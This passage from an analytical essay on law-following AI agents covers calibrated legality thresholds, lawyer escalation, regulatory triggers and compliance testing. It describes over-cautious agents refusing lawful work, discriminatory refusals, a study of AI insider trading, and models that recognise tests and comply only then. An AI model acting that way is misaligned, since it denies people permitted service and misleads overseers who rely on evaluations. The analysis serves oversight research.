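A limit of 1% is useful only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions it gives a 1% chance of being illegal are illegal. Suppose the agent estimates 0.5% when the true figure is 3%. It ends the subsidy at an expected cost of $2,970, when refusing would have had an expected cost of $970. If the limit were 50%, the same error of 2.5 percentage points would do little damage, because it would change the decision only when the probability was close to 50%, where acting and refusing cost about the same.

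To test calibration, a developer could check how many of the actions that the agent gave less than a 1% chance of being illegal were in fact illegal. If none of 300 were, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. But this test requires knowing which actions were illegal, and if lawyers disagreed about 5% of the cases, the developer could not tell a rate of 1% from one of 4%. An estimate below 1% would also be hard to defend if one of three qualified lawyers thought the action unlawful, and readers of *AIReg-Bench* sometimes disagreed that sharply.

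The agent can also escalate the decision to a lawyer. Suppose the lawyer charges $200 per case and is always right. Acting without advice is cheaper only if p × $99,000 is less than $200, which means p is below about 0.2%. Refusing without advice is cheaper only if (1 − p) × $1,000 is less than $200, which means p is above 80%. The agent should ask the lawyer whenever p is between these two values, as it would be for many decisions under a vague duty.

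O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes consult lawyers, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make the agents much less efficient. Lawyers also make mistakes, and on an unsettled question they may have no better answer than the agent. In those cases, the main benefit of asking a lawyer is that somebody with authority takes responsibility for the choice.

### Regulation that waits for cheap compliance

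If agents can check legality cheaply, that might also affect when governments bring new laws into force. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest that some AI regulations should take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. They intend it partly as a compromise between people who fear regulating AI too early and those who fear regulating it too late.

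Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. A model is covered if its training used more than $10 million of computing and it gives substantial help to an untrained person trying to engineer a pathogen. For instance, it might make success 50% more likely. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify covered models and met these conditions:

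- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that are not covered.
- It misses no more than 1% of those that are.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model, and every regulated firm can use it on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can review.

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the human review matters. If 100 of 10,000 models were covered, a tool that barely met the conditions would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so half of its warnings would be false.

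When a duty is open-ended, disagreement among lawyers limits how low a tool's error rate can go. Suppose two lawyers judge whether 100 companies took reasonable care and disagree about 30 of them. Whatever a tool answers in those 30 cases, it contradicts one of the lawyers. Its error rate, averaged across the two lawyers, therefore cannot fall below 15%, however capable the tool becomes. The trigger would never be met unless the Secretary declared one set of answers correct. That would give the duty an official meaning in advance, much as the numbers in Regulation 157 do for careful driving, and companies would be following a rule instead of a standard.

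O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that waiting for a tool that checks for a dangerous capability also has risks, because the capability could arrive first. They add that someone trying to build a model that can engineer pathogens could use the tool to score each attempt during training.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that use approved tools. A statute might treat proper use of one as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence claims. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. But an honest company could still harm people in a way the tool did not test for, and the injured could not argue that a careful company would have done more. O'Keefe and Frazier also offer the option of a presumption of reasonable care that the injured could rebut, which would leave that argument open.

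Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will bring compliance costs close to zero, so that critics can no longer use them as an argument against regulation. He counts only the work of interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports, not the cost of changing what an organisation does. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, the police still have to pay for other ways to investigate. Ohm also concedes that rules will be hard to automate if they are ambiguous or require people to consult each other. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be higher than Ohm does.

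Cheaper checking could also make a duty of reasonable care more demanding. Under the Hand formula, if the cost of reviewing a chatbot's answers fell from $200,000 a year to $2,000, a company that had been right to skip the review might become negligent for skipping it. Companies would then spend part of the savings that Ohm predicts on additional precautions.

### Perfect obedience to imperfect laws

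Legislatures write some laws on the assumption that nobody will enforce them fully. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. It gives the example of a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after the camera had issued millions in fines. Automated monitoring of websites could likewise give force to EU privacy rules that regulators rarely enforce. An AI agent that never broke a rule would have a similar effect without outside monitoring or enforcement.

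O'Keefe and colleagues reply that agents need not follow every law perfectly, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which laws an agent may break. A police officer can ignore a minor offence without announcing a policy, whereas a developer must build any tolerance into the agent, where it applies to every user.

When a duty is vague, a cautious agent may demand more than the law requires. Even if the two letters to the tenant were 95% likely to be enough, the agent would refuse to end the subsidy, because a 5% risk exceeds its limit. It might insist on a phone call and a third letter. If every agency's agent did the same, these extra steps would become common practice, and Jaeger's experiments suggest that jurors would then judge agencies by that practice. Fewer borderline cases would also reach the courts, so judges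 would have fewer opportunities to rule that two letters were enough.

Caution protects the tenant here but would not always favour the weaker party. The same agent might refuse to start paying a subsidy because it was only 95% sure the applicant qualified. The costs in the formula would then be different, since a wrongful refusal could leave somebody homeless. A single limit for all of an agency's decisions would therefore be a mistake.

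### Wording, protected traits and reasons

An agent also needs a way to interpret legal rules. Suppose a regulation states that two posted letters count as a reasonable opportunity to respond. The wording supports ending the subsidy, but the regulation's purpose may not, because one letter was returned. An agent that predicts court decisions would follow whichever approach the relevant court takes. If it expected six judges in ten to follow the wording and did not know which one would hear the case, it would put the risk of a violation at 40% and ask a lawyer. The agent would need reliable information about how judges interpret regulations, but it would not have to choose a theory of interpretation itself.

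Relying on courts in this way also gives each judge more power. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

Another objection is that refusals can discriminate. Lawfare gives the example of an agent that learns from its training that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so refuses a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can do this. Suppose that 1.2% of men and 0.4% of women who order a certain chemical use it for a crime. If the agent refuses any order with more than a 1% risk of crime, it would refuse every man, although nearly 99% of them had a lawful purpose.

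If men and women ordered equally often and the agent ignored sex, it would estimate 0.8% for everyone and refuse nobody. A developer can test whether the agent ignores sex by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the customer's sex. The agent might still rely on something that correlates with sex, such as a person's job, so the developer should also compare men's and women's refusal rates, as an employer would with a hiring tool. Any remaining difference might need a justification under the proportionality test.

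A prediction also comes without reasons, so a tenant who is told only that a court would probably uphold the decision has nothing to challenge. Researchers at the workshop described argument graphs, like those in Grabmair's VJAP, as one remedy. Kolt and colleagues would require agents to give legally valid justifications, as human decision-makers often must. A lawyer can check whether a stated reason is true and legally justifies the decision, even if that reason did not produce the answer. But the lawyer could not tell from the reason that the agent had also relied on the tenant's sex.

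### Testing whether agents obey the law

According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5's grades in law school exams were B or lower in 2022, whereas OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that knows an action is illegal can still take it. Kolt and colleagues report that most evaluations still measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether agents comply with the law while doing other work. They call compliance testing a nascent field and conclude that AI systems are not generally designed to comply with the law.

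Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. But the existing benchmarks mostly cover narrow areas such as the EU's privacy law and the AI Act. In one of them, *AIReg-Bench*, models judge documents about other systems, which does not show how a model would act itself. So there is no good general figure for how often agents obey the law, and a government that wanted to set a minimum score would first need a better test.

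Tests of content rules give a rough idea of the errors to measure. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's early 2025 results for GPT-4.5. Depending on the test, the model refused 85–99% of the requests it should have refused and answered 71–85% of those it should have answered. It therefore made both kinds of mistake that the threshold has to balance. Current models may do much better, and the tests covered OpenAI's own rules rather than laws. A test of legal compliance should still report both figures, because an agent could avoid breaking the law by refusing every task.

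Kolt and colleagues recommend giving agents realistic tasks and watching what they do. A tester might ask an agent to write an advertisement and see whether it makes fraudulent claims, or ask it to build a website and see whether it copies protected images. The tester should repeat each task, because an agent can respond differently each time, and should test the agent both with and without access to legal databases. Human workers could do the same tasks, to show whether replacing an official with an agent would make lawbreaking more or less common.

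An agent that passes such a test may still break the law later. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) questions whether developers can embed legal compliance durably in an agent. Kolt and colleagues note that some models recognise when someone is testing them, and an agent that did so could obey the law only during the test. A government should therefore keep checking a sample of the agent's real decisions after deployment. In the housing agency, lawyers would review some of the subsidies that the agent ended without asking anyone, because in those cases it was most confident that it was acting lawfully.
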